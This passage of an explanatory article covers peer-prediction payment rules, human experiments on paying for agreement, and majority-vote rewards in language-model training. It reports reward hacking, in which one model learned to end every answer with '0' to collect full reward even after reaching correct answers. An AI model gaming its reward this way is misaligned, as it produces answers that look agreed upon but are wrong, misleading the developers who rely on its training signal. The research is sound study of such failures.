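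The last column applies when two raters label the same photos and the requester computes the baseline from every pair of their reports on different photos. With a single penalty report from each rater, the baseline is always 0 or 1 and causes about half the variance in the score. Averaging over all the pairs removes nearly all of that noise. It also cancels some of the luck in the match score, because raters who happen to say "clean" more than usual tend to match more often but also have a higher baseline.

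More accurate raters need fewer photos too. If both were right 95% of the time, 51 photos would be enough at a base rate of 90%, even with a single penalty report from each.

### The fewest tasks a rule can use

A rule can favor honesty on average with far fewer tasks than it needs to do so reliably. The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule favors honesty on average with two raters and three tasks, or two tasks if the requester compares one of A's reports with two of B's. It needs so few because it relies on the raters' signals being positively related.

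Aznag and colleagues ask how many tasks a rule needs without that assumption. They require that unrelated reports earn zero on average, and that neither rater can raise the average payment by distorting their reports, whatever the joint probabilities are. As usual, each rater must use the same strategy on every task.

They prove that no rule based on three or fewer pairs of reports can do this, except one whose average pay is always zero. With two labels, let *a* and *d* be the probabilities that both raters say "clean" and that both say "offensive", and let *b* and *c* be the probabilities of the two mismatches. The proof then has four steps:

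1. The probability of any sequence of *k* report pairs is a product of *k* of these numbers, so the average pay is a polynomial of degree at most *k*.
2. The reports are unrelated exactly when the *determinant*, *ad* − *bc*, is zero, so the polynomial must be zero there.
3. The average pay can never be negative, because a rater could always raise a negative average to zero by ignoring the photos.
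4. A polynomial that reaches zero whenever the determinant does, but never goes below it, must contain the determinant squared. That has degree four, so the rule needs at least four pairs.

This limit does not apply to the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule because the third step does not hold for it. Its average pay, 2(*ad* − *bc*), has degree two but becomes negative if one rater swaps the labels.

With four or five pairs, the squared determinant is the only possible payment rule, apart from constant multiples of it. With six or more, other rules are possible. One from Aznag and colleagues pays more when the labels are unevenly distributed, and in the photo example it would pay 46% more than the squared determinant.

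### Determinant mutual information

Kong defines *determinant mutual information* as the absolute value of the determinant, but pays raters according to its square because the square, unlike the absolute value, is a polynomial. In the photo example, the determinant is 0.58 × 0.10 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0324, and its square is about 0.00105. Aznag and colleagues multiply the square by 16 so that its maximum is 1, which gives 0.0168 here.

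The rule protects an honest rater against more of the other rater's strategies than the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule does. If B swaps the labels, the determinant changes sign but its square stays the same, so an honest A loses nothing. Honesty earns A at least as much as any other strategy, whatever B does, provided both raters treat all photos alike. In 2026, Rafael Frongillo extended this result to cases where A's reports depend on several photos at once, as long as B treats all photos alike.

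The table below lists the possible payments under Aznag and colleagues' version of the rule when raters share four photos. The last column shows how often honest raters would receive each payment when 90% of photos are clean.

| Reports on the four photos | Pay | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on all four, two "clean" and two "offensive" | 8/3 | 2.0% |
| Raters disagree on all four, and each says "clean" twice | 8/3 | 0.4% |
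| Each of the four combinations occurs once | −4/3 | 3.6% |
| Anything else | 0 | 94.0% |

The scale would have to be $2.38 to cover 4 cents' worth of effort. Honest raters would then win $6.35 on about one in 41 groups of photos, lose $3.18 on about one in 28, and get nothing on the rest. It would take about 13,300 photos for their average total to be two standard deviations above zero.

Using all the photos as one large group is much more efficient. Kong's original method splits them into two halves, computes a determinant from the counts in each, and multiplies the two, so the payment depends on which photos fall in which half. Aznag and colleagues average over every possible order of the photos and prove that this gives the lowest variance of any payment with the same average and number of tasks. By their variance formula, the example would need about 680 photos. That is still about four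 times the 166 that the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule needs with a fully averaged baseline, because squaring a quantity doubles its relative error.

Squaring also weakens the reward for partial effort. A rater who looks at half the photos and guesses the rest halves the determinant, and so earns a quarter of the full pay. Kong notes that the rule may not be the best for rewarding effort. With unlimited tasks, the best rule would pay a fixed amount if the reports were at least as informative as some target, and nothing otherwise. Kong constructs a family of rules that approximate this with a finite number of tasks.

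A requester can sometimes stop early because the counts after three photos may already guarantee a payment of zero, as when both raters have said "clean" three times. In the photo example, a zero payment is certain after three photos 64% of the time, so the four-photo rule needs 3.4 photos on average.

Aznag and colleagues also describe a rule that needs at most three tasks on average, but a rater can easily exploit it. If the raters' reports on the first two photos are the same, the requester keeps sending photos until A repeats the first label, and pays A more the longer this takes. A can then earn more by giving the other label for as long as A is willing to continue.

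### More labels need more tasks

*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends the minimum to any number of labels. If both raters choose from *n* labels, a rule with these guarantees needs at least 2*n* tasks, and the squared determinant needs only that many. Three labels therefore require six tasks, a five-point scale requires ten, and the 1,000 labels of the ImageNet challenge require 2,000. These minimums are enough for the guarantees to hold on average, but they don't ensure that pay is reliable.

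If the raters have different numbers of labels, the rater with more labels earns nothing on average under such a rule. Suppose A gives one to five stars and B answers only yes or no. Kong first proves that A's average pay must be zero whenever A leaves a label unused. Any set of joint probabilities for A and B is a distorted version of one in which A uses only two of the five labels. A's average pay is zero in the two-label case, and distortion can't increase it, so it is zero in every other case too.

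The result about unused labels also holds when both raters share the same set of three or more labels. Therefore, any rule that uses a fixed number of tasks and provides the same guarantees as the determinant also fails to reward informative reports that leave a label unused.

A weaker guarantee needs only four tasks, whatever the number of labels. Kong proposes paying raters, on average, the sum of the squared entries of the Delta matrix. Raters can't gain by swapping labels, ignoring the task, or randomly mixing the two, but they can gain by merging labels. In the earlier example with apes, monkeys and leopards, an honest rater with an honest partner would earn 0.100, while one who called every monkey an ape would earn 0.130.

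### Raters who dislike risk

Pay for honest reports varies so much that a rater who dislikes losses may prefer to give a constant report, which always earns zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for rules that are *stochastically dominant*. Under such a rule, when the reference rater is honest, honesty gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy does. Honesty is then optimal for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, whatever their attitude to risk.

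The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule fails this test because constant reports avoid its lowest scores. A rule that pays more for matches on rare labels fails because always reporting the rarest label raises the chance of the highest payment. In the photo example, an honest rater matches on "offensive" 10% of the time, but a rater who always says "offensive" matches 26% of the time. Someone who needed one large payment to reach a bonus might prefer to always say "offensive", despite the lower average payment.

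Converting scores into lottery tickets removes the problem but adds noise. Zhang and colleagues measure the loss by a rule's *sensitivity*, the rate at which the average score rises with effort, divided by the score's standard deviation. If the requester turns a plain agreement score from 100 tasks into a single lottery, sensitivity falls by a factor of 10.

Dividing the tasks into *K* groups and holding a lottery for each multiplies sensitivity by the square root of *K* compared with a single lottery. But Correlated Agreement, which in the photo example is the same as the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, needs two tasks per group and rewards effort on only one of them. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, as a result, only a quarter of the tasks count towards sensitivity. In the photo example, an honest rater would need about 1,900 photos for their advantage over a constant report to reach two standard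 deviations. That is over 11 times as many as with a fully averaged baseline and no lottery.

Their alternative for two labels, *enforced agreement*, needs no lottery:

1. The requester decides in advance how many "clean" and "offensive" reports each rater should have.
2. If a rater has too many of one label, the requester switches randomly chosen reports to the other.
3. The rater then earns plain agreement pay.

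A rater can no longer match more often by overusing the common label, because the requester switches the extra reports. Zhang and colleagues prove that the rule is stochastically dominant if the signals are positively related, but the result doesn't generally hold for more than two labels.

The choice of target matters if raters might coordinate, a case the proof doesn't cover because it assumes an honest reference rater. Suppose the target for 100 photos is 74 "clean" reports, the usual number for honest raters, and the requester leaves the reference rater's reports unchanged. If everyone always says "clean", the requester switches 26 of each rater's reports, but each rater still earns 0.74 per photo, while honest raters earn about 0.67. With a target of 50, constant raters earn 0.50 and honest raters earn 0.54. The requester could choose an even split as a precaution, but this would mean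 switching about 24 of every honest rater's reports.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much a requester must pay under each rule. They simulated 50 raters who each labelled 50 of 500 tasks, with signals based on people's judgements of which chemical compounds were suitable for synthesis. Raters received a fixed bonus if their score was in the top quarter. Enforced agreement achieved the same effort for less money than any other rule, including rules that paid in proportion to the score, and its advantage grew as the required effort rose. The even-split version of enforced agreement was also more sensitive than the lottery-based rules unless the two labels were almost equally common. The simulated raters always reported what they saw, so these tests measure noise and cost but don't measure resistance to coordination.

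### Whether pay reflects the quality of ratings

A student who gets a low mark for careful grading won't be reassured that the mark is fair on average. Burrell and Schoenebeck point out that an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B. They use the term *measurement integrity* for a rule's ability to reward raters according to the quality of their actual reports. Xu and colleagues later showed that this property corresponds directly to sensitivity.

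Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated a class in which each student grades four submissions per assignment from 0 to 10. Students vary in strictness and effort. The researchers also used nearly 11,000 peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University, and compared them with the grades the course finally awarded. To reduce noise, they averaged each student's score over all possible partners.

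Even so, most of the peer-prediction rules did worse than simple baselines such as paying students for being close to the average grade. The rules that best reflected grading quality were also very vulnerable to strategic grading, so choosing a rule only for its fairness to honest graders would make dishonest grading more tempting.

In the simulation, Kong's determinant rule gave every student zero unless the researchers modified it. With 11 possible grades, the rule needs at least 22 shared tasks, because the determinant of an 11-by-11 table of counts is zero unless the graders between them use every grade.

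Burrell and Schoenebeck got better results by adding a statistical model of grading, which estimates each submission's true score and each student's strictness and reliability. The requester can then correct a strict grader's marks before scoring them. Adding the model improved both measurement integrity and resistance to strategic grading for some rules, and the rules with the best balance between the two all used it. The requester needs past data to fit such a model, whereas the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule needs only the raters' reports.

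## What people and trained language models do when paid for agreement

In one large online experiment, people settled on constant reports when the payment rule rewarded them for it. Language models can do the same when developers train them to match their own most common answer. There is less evidence that subtracting expected agreement would prevent this, and most of it comes from simulations.

### The trick-or-treat game

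In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues had groups of three or four people play children visiting a house on Halloween. Half of the houses give out M&M's 20% of the time and the other half 70% of the time, and all of them give out gummy bears otherwise. Each player secretly receives one piece of candy and tells a clown which kind it was, and the clown pays everyone by comparing their claims.

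Players kept the same partners for 20 or 30 rounds. They saw a summary of the others' past claims but couldn't send messages. The researchers told players that they could claim either candy and that the clown couldn't check. Almost 2,000 workers on Mechanical Turk took part, each earning $1 plus their average pay per round. The researchers compared five payment rules.

| Payment rule | Honest pay per round | Pay if all claim the same candy | Outcome |
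|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays $1.50, on gummy bears $1.20 | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% of groups settled on "M&M's" and 5% on honesty |
| Matching on either candy pays $1.50 | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% settled on "gummy bears" and under 4% on honesty |
| Four players; breaking unanimity pays | $0.91 | $0.80 | Under 5% settled on a fixed three-to-one split and none on honesty |
| Four players; unanimity pays very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% settled on "M&M's" and none on honesty |
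| Flat $0.90, playing alone | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

The second rule is plain agreement pay, with ten cents for a mismatch. Honesty is an equilibrium under this rule because a player with either candy expects an honest partner to have the same kind more than half the time. Players still abandoned honesty. Under the first rule, about a third of players claimed M&M's throughout the game, and another third switched to that claim partway through.

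Under the second rule, both constant claims paid the same, which the researchers had hoped would make it hard for players to choose one. But gummy bears made up 55% of all candy, and players said in the exit survey that they had deliberately settled on claiming gummy bears once they realised that others were more likely to have them.

A player who gets gummy bears several times in a row and reports them each time could be honest or just giving a constant report. Gao and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to estimate each player's most likely strategy in each round. They got almost the same results with a simpler method, identifying groups whose claims fitted one equilibrium until the end of the game.

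The third and fourth rules follow Jurca and Faltings's idea of paying most for near-agreement. They eliminated most constant reports but did not make players report honestly. Under the third, more than half of the players chose almost at random. Random choice can also be an equilibrium, because if everyone tosses a fair coin, each player earns about $0.81 per round and can't do better alone. Under the fourth, players earned $0.57 on average, more than honest groups would have earned, although almost no group reached an equilibrium.

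Only 15% to 20% of players were honest throughout under the first, third and fourth rules, compared with two thirds under flat pay. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes about as much effort as strategic reporting. That condition matters because reading the name of a candy takes no effort, so players on flat pay had nothing to gain by skipping it, whereas a moderator on flat pay saves time by not looking at the photos. The players on flat pay also had nobody to imitate because they played alone, so the payment rule may not explain the whole difference in honesty.

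Keeping the same partners probably made coordination easier, and the researchers suggest shuffling the groups after each round in future experiments. They didn't test a rule that subtracts expected agreement. In this game, honest players match 63% of the time in the same round, and their claims from different rounds would match 50.5% of the time. Subtracting the second rate from the first would have left honest players with 12.5 percentage points, while groups that always gave the same answer would have been left with zero.

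### Experiments with better results

A second experiment from 2014, by Boi Faltings, Pearl Pu and Bao Duy Tran, had more encouraging results. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes report in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* that it found simple scoring rules can encourage effort, and that workers didn't seem to coordinate on uninformative reports. They suggest that coordination may have been harder because workers had many possible reports to choose from, as in the ESP game. Gao and colleagues offered only two labels in every version of their game, so their experiment can't show whether more labels would have made coordination harder.

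Lehmann describes an experiment in which paying people for agreement improved their forecasts. Ezra Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks. They rewarded one group for accuracy and another for matching the forecasts of a panel of skilled forecasters, and gave a third group no incentive to be accurate. Both rewarded groups made significantly better forecasts than the third, and did not differ significantly from each other. People paid to match the panel spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those paid for accuracy.

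Making a good forecast takes effort, unlike naming a piece of candy, so a reward could improve the forecasts. But the reference forecasts came from a separate panel paid for accuracy, so participants couldn't earn more by settling on an answer among themselves. This makes the experiment closer to a test of trusted raters than of ordinary peers.

Gao and colleagues also mention a survey that asked psychologists whether they had used questionable research practices. More psychologists admitted to them when the researchers used the Bayesian truth serum than in a control group. The Bayesian truth serum rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

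Lehmann calls the evidence that such payment rules make people more truthful "limited and generally weak" and does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. He thinks much of the problem is complexity, because the rules with the strongest guarantees tend to be the hardest to explain to participants and therefore to test. Gao and colleagues chose a rule they could show as a small table of payments, and 79% of the workers who tried their quiz passed it. The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule would be harder to show this way because each payment also depends on reports about other tasks.

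### Simulating how strategies spread

Shnayder and colleagues simulated a large population of raters who gradually switch to better-paid strategies. If a share *x* of raters use a strategy, that share changes at the rate

*x* × (the strategy's average pay − the population's average pay).

The researchers started from different mixtures of strategies and checked whether the population became honest. A rule is more robust when more starting mixtures lead to honesty. They left out strategies that swap labels.

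Under plain agreement pay, the population could end up giving a constant report even when at least half of the raters started out honest. Miller and colleagues' forecast-based payments also led to honesty from only a limited range of starting points. Jurca and Faltings's near-agreement rule did little better. Under that rule, a population in which everyone gives the same label isn't stable, but the simulations moved towards mixtures in which almost everyone did.

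The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule did much better. With two positively related labels, honest rating took over from every starting mixture that included some honest raters. To see why, suppose a share *x* of raters are honest and the rest always give the same label. Let *h* be the pay of an honest rater whose reference rater is honest. Honest raters earn *xh* on average, and constant raters earn zero. The population average is *x*²*h*, so the honest share grows at the rate *hx*²(1 − *x*), which is positive whenever both kinds of rater are present.

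The simulations leave out the effort of looking. If looking costs *c*, honest raters earn *xh* − *c*, and honesty spreads only if *x* is greater than *c*/*h*. In the photo example with 90% clean photos, suppose looking costs 1 cent and the requester sets the payment scale at twice the minimum needed to cover that cent. Honesty then spreads only if more than half of the raters are already honest, and below that share constant reports spread instead.

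To test more than two labels, Shnayder and colleagues used the 104 peer-grading questions on which the categorical condition had mostly failed. They estimated how often students' grades occurred together on each question and ran the simulation from 100 random mixtures of strategies. The strategies included honest grading, constant grading, and others such as merging neighbouring grades or marking everything one grade higher.

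Correlated Agreement led to honesty most reliably. The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule's results varied widely from question to question, because it often pays more for merging neighbouring grades. A rule that compares a label's frequency among peers with its frequency in the whole population also did well, but only with an unlimited number of peers per submission. It did worse with three, a more realistic number for an online course.

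Some of the researchers' choices favour honesty. They added a tiny penalty for looking at a task and then misreporting, so honest strategies won ties with dishonest ones. This especially helps Correlated Agreement, under which such ties are common. The simulation also leaves out luck, which matters in small batches of tasks.

### Training a model on its own most common answer

Developers often improve language models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give answers that earn high rewards. In mathematics, a program can usually base the reward on a known correct answer. When no correct answer is known, a developer can ask the model the same question many times and treat its most common answer as correct.

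This *majority-vote reward* is a plain agreement reward whose raters are samples from one model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the model answers each question 16 times, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had already warned that a model could exploit a majority vote by answering "0" to every mathematics problem.

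This happened when Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model, on science questions. Its results on test questions improved at first but collapsed after about 500 training steps. By step 846, it was ending its answers with "0" whatever the question. It earned the full reward for answering "0" even after correctly working out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, and again after deriving the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel.

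Human raters may give constant reports to avoid the effort of examining each item, but this model, in the terms used for raters, obtained an informative signal and then submitted a constant report.

Other models failed in less extreme ways. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics even as its reward rose, which suggests that its answers agreed with each other more often without being correct more often. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had additional training on about a trillion tokens of mathematical text, improved with majority-vote rewards, in both mathematics and science.

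To test whether better preparation would help a Llama model, Rahman and colleagues then trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by worked solutions that included the reasoning. Majority-vote rewards then improved its results on test questions, but they didn't help when the solutions left out the reasoning. Similarly, in the simulations of plain agreement pay, the initial mix of strategies determined whether honesty survived.

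A complete collapse is hard to reverse. The training method compares each answer's reward with the average reward for other answers to the same question. Once every sampled answer is "0", they all get the same reward, so the comparison does not favour a different answer.

### Why majority votes often work

Rewarding a model for matching the majority vote can also work almost as well as rewarding it for correct answers. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained the larger Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems. Its score on the MATH-500 test rose from 72.4% to 79.8% with majority-vote rewards and to 82.6% with correct-answer rewards. On a test of school-level word problems, it scored slightly higher with majority-vote rewards (89.8%) than with correct-answer rewards (87.3%).

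Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step adds up the changes computed from a large batch of questions and applies the total to the whole model. In their measurements, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong majority vote on one question therefore does little harm unless wrong votes on many other questions push the model in the same direction.

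If the errors are unrelated, their total grows only with the square root of the number of questions, while the useful part of the update grows in proportion to that number. In a large enough batch, the useful part is therefore much larger than the total error, even if many of the votes are wrong. If the errors share a direction, their total grows as fast as the useful part, so larger batches don't help.

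Wilson and colleagues tested this on five models by comparing the update from majority votes with the update from correct answers. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if opposed. After correcting for sampling noise, they found a cosine of about 1 for every model.

They also made some rewards based on correct answers wrong, either at random or by a rule that depended on the answer's length. The table shows the results for one model. Figures can slightly exceed 1 because they are estimates.

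| Approximate share of rewards made wrong | Cosine, random errors | Cosine, errors based on length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

At the same error rate, random errors left the direction of training unchanged, while errors that followed a common rule could reverse it.

Majority-vote training also corrected some wrong answers to questions outside the training set. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's most common answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of training, it was right on 13 of those 66.

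Training on correct answers still gave better results. Over the same 20 steps, the share of MATH-500 problems on which the model's most common answer was right rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes, and to 84.5% with correct answers. The gains in single-answer accuracy were much closer, at 23.7 percentage points with majority votes and 26.2 with correct answers.

Majority-vote training also showed signs of unearned agreement. The gap between the average majority-vote reward and the model's accuracy grew from 9 to 15 points, but stayed at 9 to 10 points when the model was trained on correct answers.

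These results are consistent with the collapse that Rahman and colleagues found, because answering "0" to every question is a shared error, which a large batch can't cancel. Wilson and colleagues followed one model for 20 steps, while the collapse came after about 500 steps in a different model. Errors may be unrelated early in training and become shared later, but neither study followed a single model closely enough to show this.

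Zhang and colleagues tried two ways to prevent collapse. In the first, the model answers both a question and a paraphrase of it, and the majority answer to each version serves as the correct answer to the other. In the second, the majority answer comes from a copy of the model that changes more slowly. With these methods, scores on the school-level test rose to 93.7% and 92.4%. Both methods make collapse less likely, but neither removes the reward for constant answers. A model that always answers "0" would give the same answer to the paraphrase, and the slower copy would eventually do the same.

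### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, trained a model with a score that does subtract something. Two models answer the same question. A third model, called the expert, estimates the probability of the second answer before and after reading the first. The first answer's score is

log Pr(second answer, given the first) − log Pr(second answer).

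If reading the first answer raises the expert's probability for the second from 20% to 50%, the score is log 2.5, or about 0.92. If the expert's probabilities are correct, the average score is the Shannon mutual information between the two answers. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives the models a higher average score, provided all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. When their beliefs differ, the equilibrium result holds approximately for a large and varied enough group of models.

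The researchers tested the score on 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To repair it, they collected answers from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which had instructions to deceive, and scored the answers using an expert model with only 135 million parameters. They then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair.

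This recovered most of the lost accuracy without using any correct answers. It also worked better than asking a model to judge each answer directly, even a model with 7 billion parameters. A separate test measured how well the scores distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times larger than the judge, but the prediction score still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger than the expert.

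These tests were easier than the one that Qwen2.5-3B failed. Three of the four copies answering the questions had no instructions to deceive, so there were plenty of honest answers that could be used to predict one another. The researchers also collected all the answer pairs before training, so the model couldn't learn to exploit the score as it trained, as Qwen2.5-3B did with majority votes. Their proofs cover models that deceive independently, and they leave most of the problem of collusion to future research.

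Constant answers could be a problem here because the subtracted term is the expert's prediction and doesn't come from answers to other questions. If every model always answered "0" and the expert gave "0" a probability of 1 both before and after it received the first answer, the score would be zero. But the small expert had no additional training and might initially give "0" a low probability. If that probability rose from 1% to 50% after the first "0", every such answer would score log 50, or about 3.9. The Dasgupta–Ghosh baseline avoids this because it rises when reports are constant.

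### A baseline from other questions

None of these training studies tested a baseline calculated from the model's answers to other questions. To see how one might work, suppose half of a model's answers to the sucrose question are "0" and 30% are "68.4". On other questions, 40% of its answers are "0" and none are "68.4".

| Reward | Answering "0" | Answering "68.4" |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with another random answer to the question | 0.5 | 0.3 |
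| The same, minus the answer's frequency on other questions | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Agreement with the majority answer | 1 | 0 |
| The same, minus the answer's frequency on other questions | 0.6 | 0 |

Subtracting the baseline makes "68.4" the better choice when the reward is for agreeing with another randomly chosen answer, but not when it is for matching the majority vote, because "68.4" is the second most common answer and so earns nothing. The deduction must also depend on the answer given, because the training method only compares rewards within each question.

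*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) develops the theory of a similar reward. The model answers a question twice. If the answers differ, the first earns −1. If they match, the model answers randomly chosen new questions until one of its answers matches the first. The reward is the number of new answers this takes, minus 1.

A model that always says "0" matches itself on the first new question and earns nothing. An answer that the model gives to one question in 50 takes an average of 50 new questions to match, so it earns an average of 49 if the second answer agrees. Radanovic and colleagues' rule, which divides by a label's frequency, pays the same on average. Waiting for a match avoids the error of estimating that frequency from a small sample, but there is no limit to the number of answers it may require.

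Robertson proves that the average reward measures how much an answer reveals about which question the model was asked. But an answer can identify the question without being correct. A model that repeated the first number in each question would always agree with itself and rarely give the same answer to different questions. It would earn a high reward for the same reason that raters do under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule when they report a photo's format.
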